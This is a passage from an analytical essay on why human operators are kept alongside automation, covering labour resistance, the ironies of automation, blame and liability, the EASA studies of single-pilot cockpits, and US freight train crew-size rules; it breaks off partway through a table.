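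There are many other possible cases of restraint. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that they started or considered, and risk and cost together ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Restraint is probably more common than it looks, because machines that nobody built leave few records and historians may assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. But these cases cannot show that restraint is routine without a count of the times people went ahead. Some of the abandoned projects also needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, whereas carmakers can sell driver assistance long before a car can drive itself.

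### Where restraint should last

Together, these arguments suggest that restraint lasts where a gatekeeper can refuse approval and where failures are costly and visible. Air travel meets both conditions, since investigators can usually trace a crash to its causes and the companies responsible pay heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Social media regulators have been slow to act, and competition from TikTok has pushed other platforms to rely more on the algorithms. Automation that causes harm gradually, or harms people who cannot tell what caused it, will probably meet much less resistance.

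The competition view and this one differ most clearly over when the human leaves. If competition decides, the human leaves once the savings are large enough, even if the safety evidence has not changed. Gatekeepers would instead keep the human until there is good evidence that the machine is at least as safe, which is roughly what the European regulator asked for when it studied flights with one pilot. An industry that removed its operators after producing that evidence would therefore fit this view, but a regulator that allowed operators to be removed as the savings grew, without better evidence, would count against it.

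## The view that humans are kept for reasons other than safety

A person may stay at the controls for reasons that have little to do with safety. Workers want to keep their jobs, and a company may want someone to blame when a machine fails. Psychologists have found that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely go wrong, so it isn't clear how much safety the person adds. On this view, the approval costs K, the lost revenue R and how the law assigns blame can keep humans in place even where ΔH, the added harm from removing them, is close to zero.

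### Resistance from people who would lose

People who dislike a new machine can refuse to buy what it makes but cannot stop others from buying it, so they turn to guilds, courts and governments. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) lists licensing, tariffs and safety regulation among the legal means that people with a stake in older methods have used to block innovations. After a Nuremberg coppersmith invented an improved lathe in 1561, the city council, influenced by the metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his craft. The council then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one.

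Mokyr sets out the politics more formally in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996). A society's decision about a new technique is

G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V,

where G_M is the choice the market would make, G_D is the choice of an authority such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and G_V is the result of a popular vote. The weights are roughly the share of cases that each method settles. People who expect to lose in the market try to reduce α and then lobby whoever decides instead.

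Mokyr observes that uncertainty about public health and safety almost always reduces α. A group with jobs to protect therefore has a reason to talk about safety even if its members care mostly about pay. Many people are sincerely worried about safety, though. Disasters such as asbestos and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, left the public wanting governments to check new products.

The workers who lose from automation are often easier to organize than the people who gain from it. Suppose a machine costs 10,000 workers $50,000 a year each and saves 100 million customers $8 a year each. The customers gain $800 million in total and the workers lose $500 million, but hardly any customers will write to a politician over $8. The workers' advantage shrinks when a few large companies keep the savings, as airlines might, because those companies can afford lobbyists too.

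Owners of old machines have seldom fought new ones, according to Mokyr, because they can switch. A mill owner with an outdated water wheel could buy a steam engine. Workers who had spent twenty years learning a trade could not replace their skills with a purchase, so the strongest resistance should come from experienced workers whose skills are of little use elsewhere.

Whether workers succeed in blocking a machine depends heavily on the government. England banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woolen cloth, in 1551 after fierce opposition from workers in the trade, and Parliament kept the ban until 1809. A rule can evidently last for centuries even if it has little to do with safety. The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, failed. According to Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies*, the government sent 12,000 troops against machine-breakers, more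 than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808.

The Luddites had good reason to object. Frey (2019) reports in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* that output per worker in Britain grew by 46% between 1770 and 1840 while average real wages stagnated. Frey adds that the Luddites had no political rights, whereas workers today can vote. An LSE review of Frey's book *The Technology Trap* quotes its premise that whether workers lose their jobs to robots depends on "the societal distribution of political power".

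### Protecting jobs or protecting the public

Motives are usually mixed, and some resistance to new technology protects everyone, because most inventions fail and nobody can reliably predict which ones will. But a few signs can help an outsider judge what a particular rule is for.

One way to tell whether an objection to a machine is about safety is to look at what ends it. If a union accepts an unchanged machine in return for a job guarantee, it was probably worried about jobs. This evidence is strongest when the supposed danger is to the public, because a job guarantee does not protect passengers or bystanders. Mokyr notes that workers sometimes oppose machines that would benefit them, to bargain for a larger share of the gains.

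The wording of a rule is another clue to its purpose. A rule meant for safety should specify what the person must be able to do and how much training and rest they need, while a rule meant to protect jobs is more likely to specify how many people the employer must hire, or from which trade. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild in Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to make furniture from bent wood, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. It did not complain about the quality of his chairs. Still, a rule's purpose can change while its wording stays the same. Many guilds wrote their rules to protect a reputation for quality, and those rules only later kept production methods from changing.

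It also helps to compare the cost of a rule with the harm it prevents. If each year a rule keeps 10,000 workers in their jobs at $100,000 each and prevents two deaths, it costs $500 million per life saved. Someone who cared only about safety could save many more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

Public opinion gives some support to the sceptics. Frey and Rahbari cite a 2017 Pew survey in which 85% of American respondents favored policies to restrict machines to hazardous work, which would leave the safe jobs to people. But respondents were probably thinking of danger to the worker, so the survey is weaker evidence of attitudes to aircraft or trains, where a mistake can kill members of the public.

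### The ironies of automation

Even a rule that regulators wrote purely for safety may not make anyone safer. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and cockpits to explain why. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator still has to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

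Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. But operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need to be more skilled than average.

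Knowledge of the plant fades too. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never get that practice. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that long.

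Monitoring the machine is also hard. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, Bainbridge calls deciding when to overrule it "an impossible task", because the operator has no sound basis for the decision.

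The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because operators get less practice. An operator who has to step in once a week gets about fifty chances a year to practice, but one whose machine fails once a decade may never have handled a real failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge also gave reasons for keeping people that do not depend on how well they perform. Automating some tasks would cost more than it was worth, and the public would not accept dangerous systems with nobody in charge. Operators who now only monitored might insist on high pay as the last sign of their former status.

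### Blame for the nearest person

People can take the blame for a machine that they barely control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. A backup supply failed because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off pumps that had started automatically. More than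 a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters and had cut corners on testing valves.

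This case shows where blame falls after an accident, but not why companies keep operators. Elish says a moral crumple zone can arise unintentionally. Blame can explain staffing only if the company gains from having a person there. It can gain if it pays for a smaller share of the harm when a person is present, as under a safe harbor, even if that person makes the system more dangerous. Suppose the company pays 20% of an expected $1.2 million in harm with a person present, and 50% of an expected $1 million without one. The person then cuts the company's expected bill from $500,000 to $240,000. If removing that person would save only $200,000 in other costs, the company keeps the more dangerous arrangement.

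Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, so having an employee to blame does little to protect a company from claims for damages. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, an Uber employee, was watching a television show. As Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. A human operator should protect a company better when the operator is not its employee, such as a carmaker's customer who is driving or a software firm's customer who is a doctor.

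### Laws that require a human

Many governments have made human oversight a condition for using algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight guidance documents, and ten about controversial American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. The requirements vary in strictness. European data protection law restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing", while Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition.

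Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could do what these rules required, and most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do it reliably. One reason is that people rely too heavily on an algorithm's advice. Htin describes an experiment with a simulated fire in which every participant followed a robot guide instead of taking a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Officials may also get little feedback. For example, a judge who jails a defendant because of a high risk score never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

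Green argues that having a human overseer changes which algorithms governments adopt, so an overseer who catches only a few errors may not be better than none. An agency can buy a doubtful system on the understanding that someone will check it, and then blame that person when the system goes wrong.

Green would allow some algorithms, but would not let them decide alone. Before using one, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then have to review this justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it. An algorithm that violated basic rights would be rejected however many people supervised it. Green studied decisions about individuals, such as bail and welfare, so his findings may not carry over fully to pilots or train drivers,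 who can often see for themselves that something is wrong.

Htin, a lawyer, makes a similar criticism of newer laws. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a California bill would require human approval before an AI system acts on critical infrastructure. American courts often treat someone as negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system because it detects signs of tumors that doctors cannot see. No amount of effort would let a doctor check those findings by eye, so B is effectively infinite and the formula gives no useful standard. If the law still requires the check, the doctor breaks the law just by using the system.

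Htin would put more of the duty on companies. A company that deploys AI would be negligent if it gave somebody an oversight job that wasn't designed for human abilities. When an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognized safety standard. These changes would also make a safe harbor harder to abuse. If a law reduces liability for any system with a human in it, companies have a reason to hire somebody just to be present.

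### When a second person helps

These criticisms apply mostly to badly designed jobs. A second person reduces errors only by actually checking. Suppose two people working independently each miss 10% of serious errors. Together they miss only 1%. But if the second person trusts the first instead of checking in half of cases, the pair miss 5.5%, and if the second person always does so, they miss 10%.

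Good design can help with that. Htin suggests that judges should record their own view before seeing the computer's risk score, and explain any large difference between the two. Bainbridge recommends letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce failures that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a problem to remove, although training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without that variation.

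People also need enough time to respond. A person may be able to diagnose a fault that develops over several minutes, but one that destroys a reactor in seconds needs an automatic response. Checking a computer's work can also overload people. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Even two trained people can miss a fault. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, its pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned. Htin partly blames a lack of practice in recognizing uneven engine thrust.

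All of this costs money. Bainbridge points out that a computer may have to work more slowly or use a less efficient method so that an operator can follow its decisions, which gives up some of the gain from automating. A company's willingness to pay for simulators and accept a slower machine is also evidence that it wants a real check, since a company that wants somebody to blame only has to pay a wage.

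### Bargaining power and blame

If the sceptics are right, humans will keep jobs where workers can strike or lobby effectively, and where companies benefit from having somebody else to blame. Accident rates will matter much less. A powerful union could delay approval of a machine with an excellent safety record for decades, and mediocre machines might spread quickly where workers had no union. A failed strike or a change in liability law should affect staffing more than new safety data.

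Airlines are a difficult test because their pilots have strong unions and their accidents can kill hundreds of people, so either safety or bargaining power could explain the second pilot. The two explanations are easier to separate on many docks, where unions are strong but the public is in less danger, and in taxis, where drivers have less bargaining power and there are crash data to compare. The sceptical view would be much less plausible if members of a strong union lost their jobs soon after good evidence showed that the machine was safer, or if regulators kept a human whom no union was defending and no company could usefully blame.

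## Airliner cockpits: does restraint last once a smaller crew is cheaper?

Airlines have already cut the cockpit crew once. Many large jets of the 1970s needed three people to fly them, and their successors need two. Aircraft manufacturers now want only one pilot at the controls for part of each long flight.

### How the flight engineer left

The Boeing 707, the 727 and the early 747 carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Smaller jets such as the Douglas DC-9 had only two pilots. By the late 1970s, automation could do enough of the engineer's work for manufacturers to plan larger jets with two-person cockpits.

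The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in the United States, opposed two-person crews, arguing that a third person made flying safer by sharing the work and watching for other aircraft. It also had jobs to protect, because many of the people in the third seat were its members. At some airlines, including United, union pressure kept a third person in the cockpit of the Boeing 737, although the US regulator had approved the aircraft for a crew of two.

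In early 1981 the union threatened to stop work over crew size, and President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the issue. Two-pilot jets had been flying for more than fifteen years by then, so the task force could compare accident records. It found no good evidence that a third person made jets safer, and it concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new models. The union had agreed in advance to accept the result. Boeing then converted some 767s it had built with an engineer's seat to two-pilot cockpits, and the 747 model that entered service in 1989 had no engineer.

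A strong union gave way within months of an independent finding, which counts against the idea that bargaining power alone keeps people in cockpits. The evidence also came before the change, which fits the idea that gatekeepers decide. But competition may have influenced the timing. After Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978, an airline that paid for a third crew member was more exposed to rivals that did not.

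Going from two pilots to one is a bigger step than going from three to two. Suppose that any given pilot collapses on one flight in a million, and that collapses are independent. Both pilots would collapse on one flight in a trillion, so a third person would barely reduce the risk of having nobody able to fly. With a single pilot, an industry that makes 30 million flights a year would have about 30 a year with nobody able to fly. Collapses are not fully independent, since smoke or bad food can affect everyone, but the gap is still very large. A single pilot also has nobody in the cockpit to check their work.

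The accident record supports the same conclusion. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US figures for 1980 to 1989. Pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charters and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with one pilot.

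### What the manufacturers asked for

The law limits how long pilots can work, so long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot to let two stay at the controls while another rests. Manufacturers told EASA that cockpit automation was now good enough for a crew of two to take turns resting during the cruise, with the other pilot flying alone.

In June 2025, a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre published a study that EASA had commissioned. The researchers used simulators to test the manufacturers' plan, called extended minimum-crew operations. They assessed flights with only one pilot on board by reviewing existing research and the rules for small aircraft.

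European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control, so the other pilot can in practice be alone for over an hour. The manufacturers' plan would lengthen this to between 120 and 150 minutes and make it a routine part of the flight. Zon and Roelen (2025) describe the conditions in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The autopilot has to be on, with no serious faults and no bad weather ahead. The pilots hold a briefing before one of them leaves and another when that pilot returns. The rest period ends early if anything goes wrong that the lone pilot can't easily handle.

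The researchers asked whether such a flight would be as safe as one with two pilots at work throughout. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, since a new way of flying can fail because it is more dangerous or just because there isn't enough evidence that it's not.

### Two small simulator experiments

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes an experiment on sleep and fatigue with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep, to mimic an early start. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat.

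Two crews completed a solo period of two and a half hours. For the other three, an airport closure ended it after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The researchers wanted to know whether a pilot who had just woken would slow the crew down. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess people often feel after waking, can last up to 35 minutes.

The newly woken crews were about as fast at the urgent steps as crews whose first officer had been awake for about an hour. They pushed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. They took longer to clear the warning completely (6.1 minutes, compared with 2.3), but that step isn't urgent. But in one of the three crews, the woken pilot judged himself unfit to help, so the captain did both jobs.

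The pilot flying alone may have been a bigger concern than the one resting. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One said that a bored, tired captain might be more of a problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up. The experiment had no comparison crews with both pilots on duty, so it can't show how much of the fatigue came from flying alone. The captains also had to go without coffee, which they would normally have drunk to stay alert.

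The other experiment, reported in Niedermeier and Buch's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025), tested pilots' decisions in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two scenarios. In the first, a passenger became ill while the weather closed the most convenient airport. In the second, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. This time the first officer flew alone while the captain was meant to be resting, though the captains actually waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and did not sleep.

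In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer began diverting to another airport without waiting for the captain to return and complete the recovery period. In four of those eight, the crew later chose a different airport. One first officer had picked a closed airport and realized the mistake only while explaining the plan to the captain. Another switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed because a warning sounded.

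The procedure barred returning captains from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, in case they were groggy, but the wait caused problems of its own. One first officer kept flying toward Iceland until the captain could take part, which left fewer airports within easy reach during a serious failure. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain did not fully follow the rule. These captains had not been asleep, so their impatience is understandable, but the pilots who did sleep in the A320 experiment also thought a fixed wait was unrealistic. Zon and Roelen note that people are poor judges of their own grogginess, so letting pilots decide when they are ready isn't an easy solution.

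Even with the second pilot back, three of the nine crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations after the hydraulic failures. They concluded that the nearby runways were too short and flew to London, about an hour farther away, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether the omission was deliberate.

These experiments could reveal problems but, as the researchers say, were far too small to measure accident risk. Even 18 perfect runs in the A350 would have been consistent with serious errors in about 15% of such runs.

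### What the second pilot does

The main difficulties were noticing that a pilot had become incapacitated, recovering from sleep, and checking for mistakes. For each, the researchers looked for something that could replace the second pilot.

Pilots watch each other without really trying. In a 1971 study that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. With only one pilot in the cockpit, a cabin crew member could check every 15 minutes instead. If incapacitation were equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait for a check would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long, and the crew member might still miss subtle signs. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew to do the checks.

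Sensors could monitor the pilot continuously. Cameras can measure how far the eyelids have closed, but sunglasses and changing light make them less reliable. Pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes or other intrusive equipment. A system could also look for strange control inputs, but in cruise a pilot can go hours without needing to touch the controls. Zon and Roelen concluded that no available equipment was as good as a second pilot, especially at spotting a pilot who was confused or drowsy but still conscious.

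Milder problems of that kind may be fairly common. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that the 4,161 European pilots who answered survey questions about incapacitation had noticed subtle signs of it in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours. At that rate, such signs would occur in about one in 200 solo periods of two and a half hours. This is a rough guide at best, because the survey did not define "subtle" and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness.

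Checking is harder to replace because a useful check has to be independent. One pilot reads back an instruction and the other confirms the setting, or one proposes an airport and the other asks about its weather. A computer can do some of this when the right answer is known in advance, for example by confirming that a pilot is about to shut down the engine that is on fire, but it cannot yet check every decision. Pilots who check themselves may repeat a mistake because they still have the misunderstanding that caused it. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that solved this problem.

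Some of the other problems were more basic. A pilot alone at the controls has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically think clearly for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

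The manufacturers said that new systems, including sensors to detect an incapacitated pilot and displays to bring a returning pilot up to date, would deal with many of these dangers. But they did not give the researchers details, and Zon and Roelen repeatedly say they could not estimate how well the systems would work. The study is therefore good evidence about today's cockpits but weak evidence about the aircraft manufacturers hope to build. The manufacturers may have been protecting trade secrets, or the systems may not have been finished. Either way, the manufacturers would have to show the systems to a regulator before selling them for this purpose.

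### When a smaller crew saves money

Manufacturers want solo cruising, but Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit from it because they assumed the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same.

Suppose an airline flies an 11-hour route once a day in each direction, and each pilot costs $250,000 a year and flies 800 hours (round numbers, not figures from any airline). The route needs about 8,000 hours of flying a year, so filling each place in the crew takes ten pilots and costs $2.5 million a year.

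If the law requires three pilots on an 11-hour flight, having one pilot fly alone during cruise saves the airline nothing, because it still pays all three, plus the cost of new equipment and training. If the law allowed two pilots who took turns sleeping, the airline would save $2.5 million a year, or about $11 per passenger with 300 people on each flight.

New costs would offset part of that saving. Suppose equipment and training cost $800,000 a year. Pilots in both experiments also worried that a crew that had to cut a rest period short might reach its legal limit before the destination. If this forced 1% of the 730 yearly flights to divert, at $100,000 each, it would cost another $730,000. The saving would then fall to about $1 million.

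| | Hours limits unchanged | Two pilots allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots on each flight | 3 | 2 |
| Saving on pilots | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Equipment and training | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Early landings | $0 | $0.73 million |
| Net result for the year | $0.8 million loss | $0.97 million gain |

The assumption about hours limits is open to question, however. An annex to the same study defines extended minimum-crew operations as flights made longer by letting a minimum crew rest on board. Since the idea was meant to allow longer flights with two pilots, manufacturers pursuing it presumably also hoped for new limits. With the same aircraft and the same pilots, the cost gap S in the inequality is zero or negative under one rule and positive under another.

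Single-pilot flights would save much more, because they would also cut the crew on short routes, where two pilots are already the minimum. At the same rates, a short-haul jet that flies 3,200 hours a year needs four pilots for each cockpit seat. Removing one seat would save $1 million a year per aircraft, or $300 million for a fleet of 300, before the cost of the technology.

That technology would have to be very good. If the only pilot collapses during takeoff, the aircraft has to detect the collapse almost instantly, then either stop or keep flying, choose an airport and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that such an aircraft could in effect fly itself, and that the pilot would mainly make decisions in situations nobody had foreseen. Once such an aircraft existed, an airline might reasonably ask why it was paying for a pilot at all.

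Moving the second pilot to the ground doesn't solve the problem either. If each flight has its own ground pilot, the airline saves little money and has to maintain a secure radio link. If one ground pilot looks after several flights, the airline saves more, but that pilot spends hours monitoring and may then face a sudden emergency, which is the job Bainbridge thought people did badly.

### Regulators, manufacturers and unions

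EASA can block airlines from leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise because it certifies aircraft and controls the rules for flying them. Its rules bind every European airline, so none loses customers to a European rival with a smaller crew.

Manufacturers have been the main advocates of smaller crews, and airlines would get most of the savings. According to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), Airbus, Dassault and Embraer took part in the consultation, as did the airlines' international association and two federations of pilots' unions. The subject was so sensitive that in September 2023 EASA asked the researchers to stop updating and promoting their website. They also dropped plans for a LinkedIn account and stayed away from public conferences.

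The unions' influence on the findings is harder to judge. Fischer and colleagues recruited partly through pilots' unions, and much of their evidence on fatigue consists of pilots' own ratings. Pilots who feared for their jobs had some reason to report that flying alone was exhausting. But Niedermeier and Buch recorded the mistakes over airports on video, and the lack of a good incapacitation sensor doesn't depend on pilots' opinions.

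Unions have been open about having more than one motive for opposing smaller crews. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has joined a pilots' campaign for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* lists cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers among the workers the federation is bringing into the campaign. Some of these workers, such as baggage handlers, have no special knowledge of cockpit safety but do have a reason to worry about automation.

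The campaign also calls for a fixed crew size instead of a standard that a new cockpit could meet, which is more typical of a rule that protects jobs. EASA's current rule also sets a crew size, but the agency has described what would make it reconsider. The unions accepted the evidence for a smaller crew in 1981. If a future cockpit met EASA's standard and they still rejected it, that would be good evidence that jobs were their main concern.

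### What has changed since the study

EASA responded to the findings by turning its rulemaking toward better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It says a "smart cockpit", which would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, might eventually allow new ways of flying, but would first have to be shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot service. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, took this to mean that single-pilot airliners had stalled for now.

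Work on the technology has continued. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving toward specific requirements for AI in different parts of aviation, and that companies demonstrated AI systems for cockpits in Cologne. An Airbus A350 has already taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls. But *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* (Dubois) suggests that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for years without support from regulators.

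One argument for starting single-pilot flights with cargo is that freighters carry no passengers. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say that the number of passengers who could die is one of the main reasons for requiring two pilots in large aircraft. But a freighter could still crash into a city, and it has nobody in the cabin to check on a lone pilot. Adding a trained backup person would use up some of the money saved.

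In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved away from smaller crews on some business jets by ending exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemptions had lasted 40 years and that ending them affected about 1,250 aircraft. The FAA cited safety concerns and widespread failures to follow the rules on training and operations, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citations*.

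So a regulator can bring back a second pilot even after owners have gone decades without paying for one. The case also shows that an exemption conditional on extra training is only as safe as the training pilots actually get. The FAA took a long time to withdraw this exemption.

The decision may not last, either. By October, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford was open to another way of letting one pilot fly these jets, and thought extra training and changes to the aircraft could merit consideration (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*). Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, describes a possible route through the FAA's process for approving modifications to an existing design. Owners were evidently still pressing the FAA, but it was at least discussing changes to the aircraft and the training rather than simply a return to the old exemption.

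### Automation as a backup

Manufacturers can sell automation that helps in an emergency without reducing the crew. Some small aircraft have an emergency autoland system, which picks an airport and lands if the pilot can't. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself when it detects that the pilot can no longer fly.

Larger aircraft have more limited versions. *ATM Consideration*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes a Dassault system certified since 2013. If the cabin loses pressure above 30,000 feet while the autopilot is on, the aircraft turns left and descends to 15,000 feet, where people can breathe more easily. The Airbus A350 has a similar system that acts if the crew does not respond to a warning.

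These systems are easier to approve because they mostly take over when the alternative is worse. An autoland system that works 95% of the time would be a terrible replacement for a healthy pilot, since it would fail on one flight in 20. But as a backup for pilots who collapse while flying alone, it would save 95% of the aircraft that would otherwise crash. In the inequality, ΔH is therefore strongly negative when the system is a backup and enormous when it replaces the pilot.

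These systems may also eventually allow airlines to remove the second pilot. Each system takes over something that the other pilot would have done, and years of use with two pilots on board would produce the kind of record that EASA wants. Airlines would have to pay for the systems during those years without saving any wages, so manufacturers need to sell them on safety alone at first.

### Was this restraint?

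The industry's restraint in keeping a second pilot has not yet had a real test. No manufacturer has shown that a large airliner flown by one pilot for the whole flight could cope if that pilot collapsed. The technology for letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, while the other rests, is closer to ready, but the researchers could not establish that this was safe enough, and it would not save money under the current limits on pilots' hours. The case therefore fails two of the five conditions for restraint, that the alternative works and that it is cheaper.

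The rules are part of the reason a smaller crew saves nothing, and they may have kept the technology from becoming a finished, tempting product that would have tested whether the rules would last. This is consistent with Hunt's finding that aviation companies waited for standards before selling AI systems.

The flight engineer is better evidence, because two-pilot jets were in service, saved money and had a long safety record. Once people had seen this, the third crew member lasted only as long as the older aircraft did. This suggests aviation's caution is real but depends on whether the smaller crew has a proven record. If smart cockpits build up a similar record over the next few decades, airlines will have a much stronger case for removing the second pilot than they do now, and a strong incentive to make it, with $1 million a year per aircraft at stake.

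## Trains, docks and elevators: is it safety or job protection?

Comparing freight trains, container docks and elevators helps to show whether safety or workers' bargaining power keeps people at the controls, which can't be determined from airliners alone. Workers in all three have at some point been able to halt much of a city's or a country's business, but only trains regularly put whole towns at risk. In each case, staffing decisions could have been based on accident evidence or on workers' power to stop work.

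### The two-person train crew

A US freight train usually carries an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The average crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). No federal rule set a minimum until 2024. The largest railroads kept conductors partly because their union contracts required them. In 2014 BNSF, one of those railroads, negotiated a deal to run trains with one person on much of its network, but union members voted it down.

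The push for a federal rule began with a disaster in Canada. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train on a slope near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It was carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The locomotive caught fire after the engineer left. Firefighters shut it down, as railroad policy required, and the air holding its brakes then leaked away. The engineer had set seven hand brakes, but investigators calculated that the train needed at least 17. The train rolled about seven miles, reached 65 mph and derailed in the center of town, where the oil ignited and killed 47 people.

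A second person might have set more brakes. The engineer tested the hand brakes while the locomotive's air brakes were still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold by themselves. A careful colleague could have noticed this, unless they trusted the engineer too much to check. Occupational Health & Safety (2014) quotes the official report's finding that "it could not be concluded" whether the one-person crew contributed to the mistake.

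Canada quickly banned one-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods. The month after the disaster, the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee to study crew size, but the committee's working group could not agree on a recommendation. The FRA then reversed its position on crew size twice.

| Year | Decision | Reasoning about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FRA proposes a two-person minimum | It has no reliable data on whether one-person crews are more or less safe |
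| 2019 | FRA withdraws the proposal and tries to block state crew-size laws | Its accident data do not show that one-person crews are less safe |
| 2021 | An appeals court strikes down the withdrawal | FRA did not properly address safety concerns |
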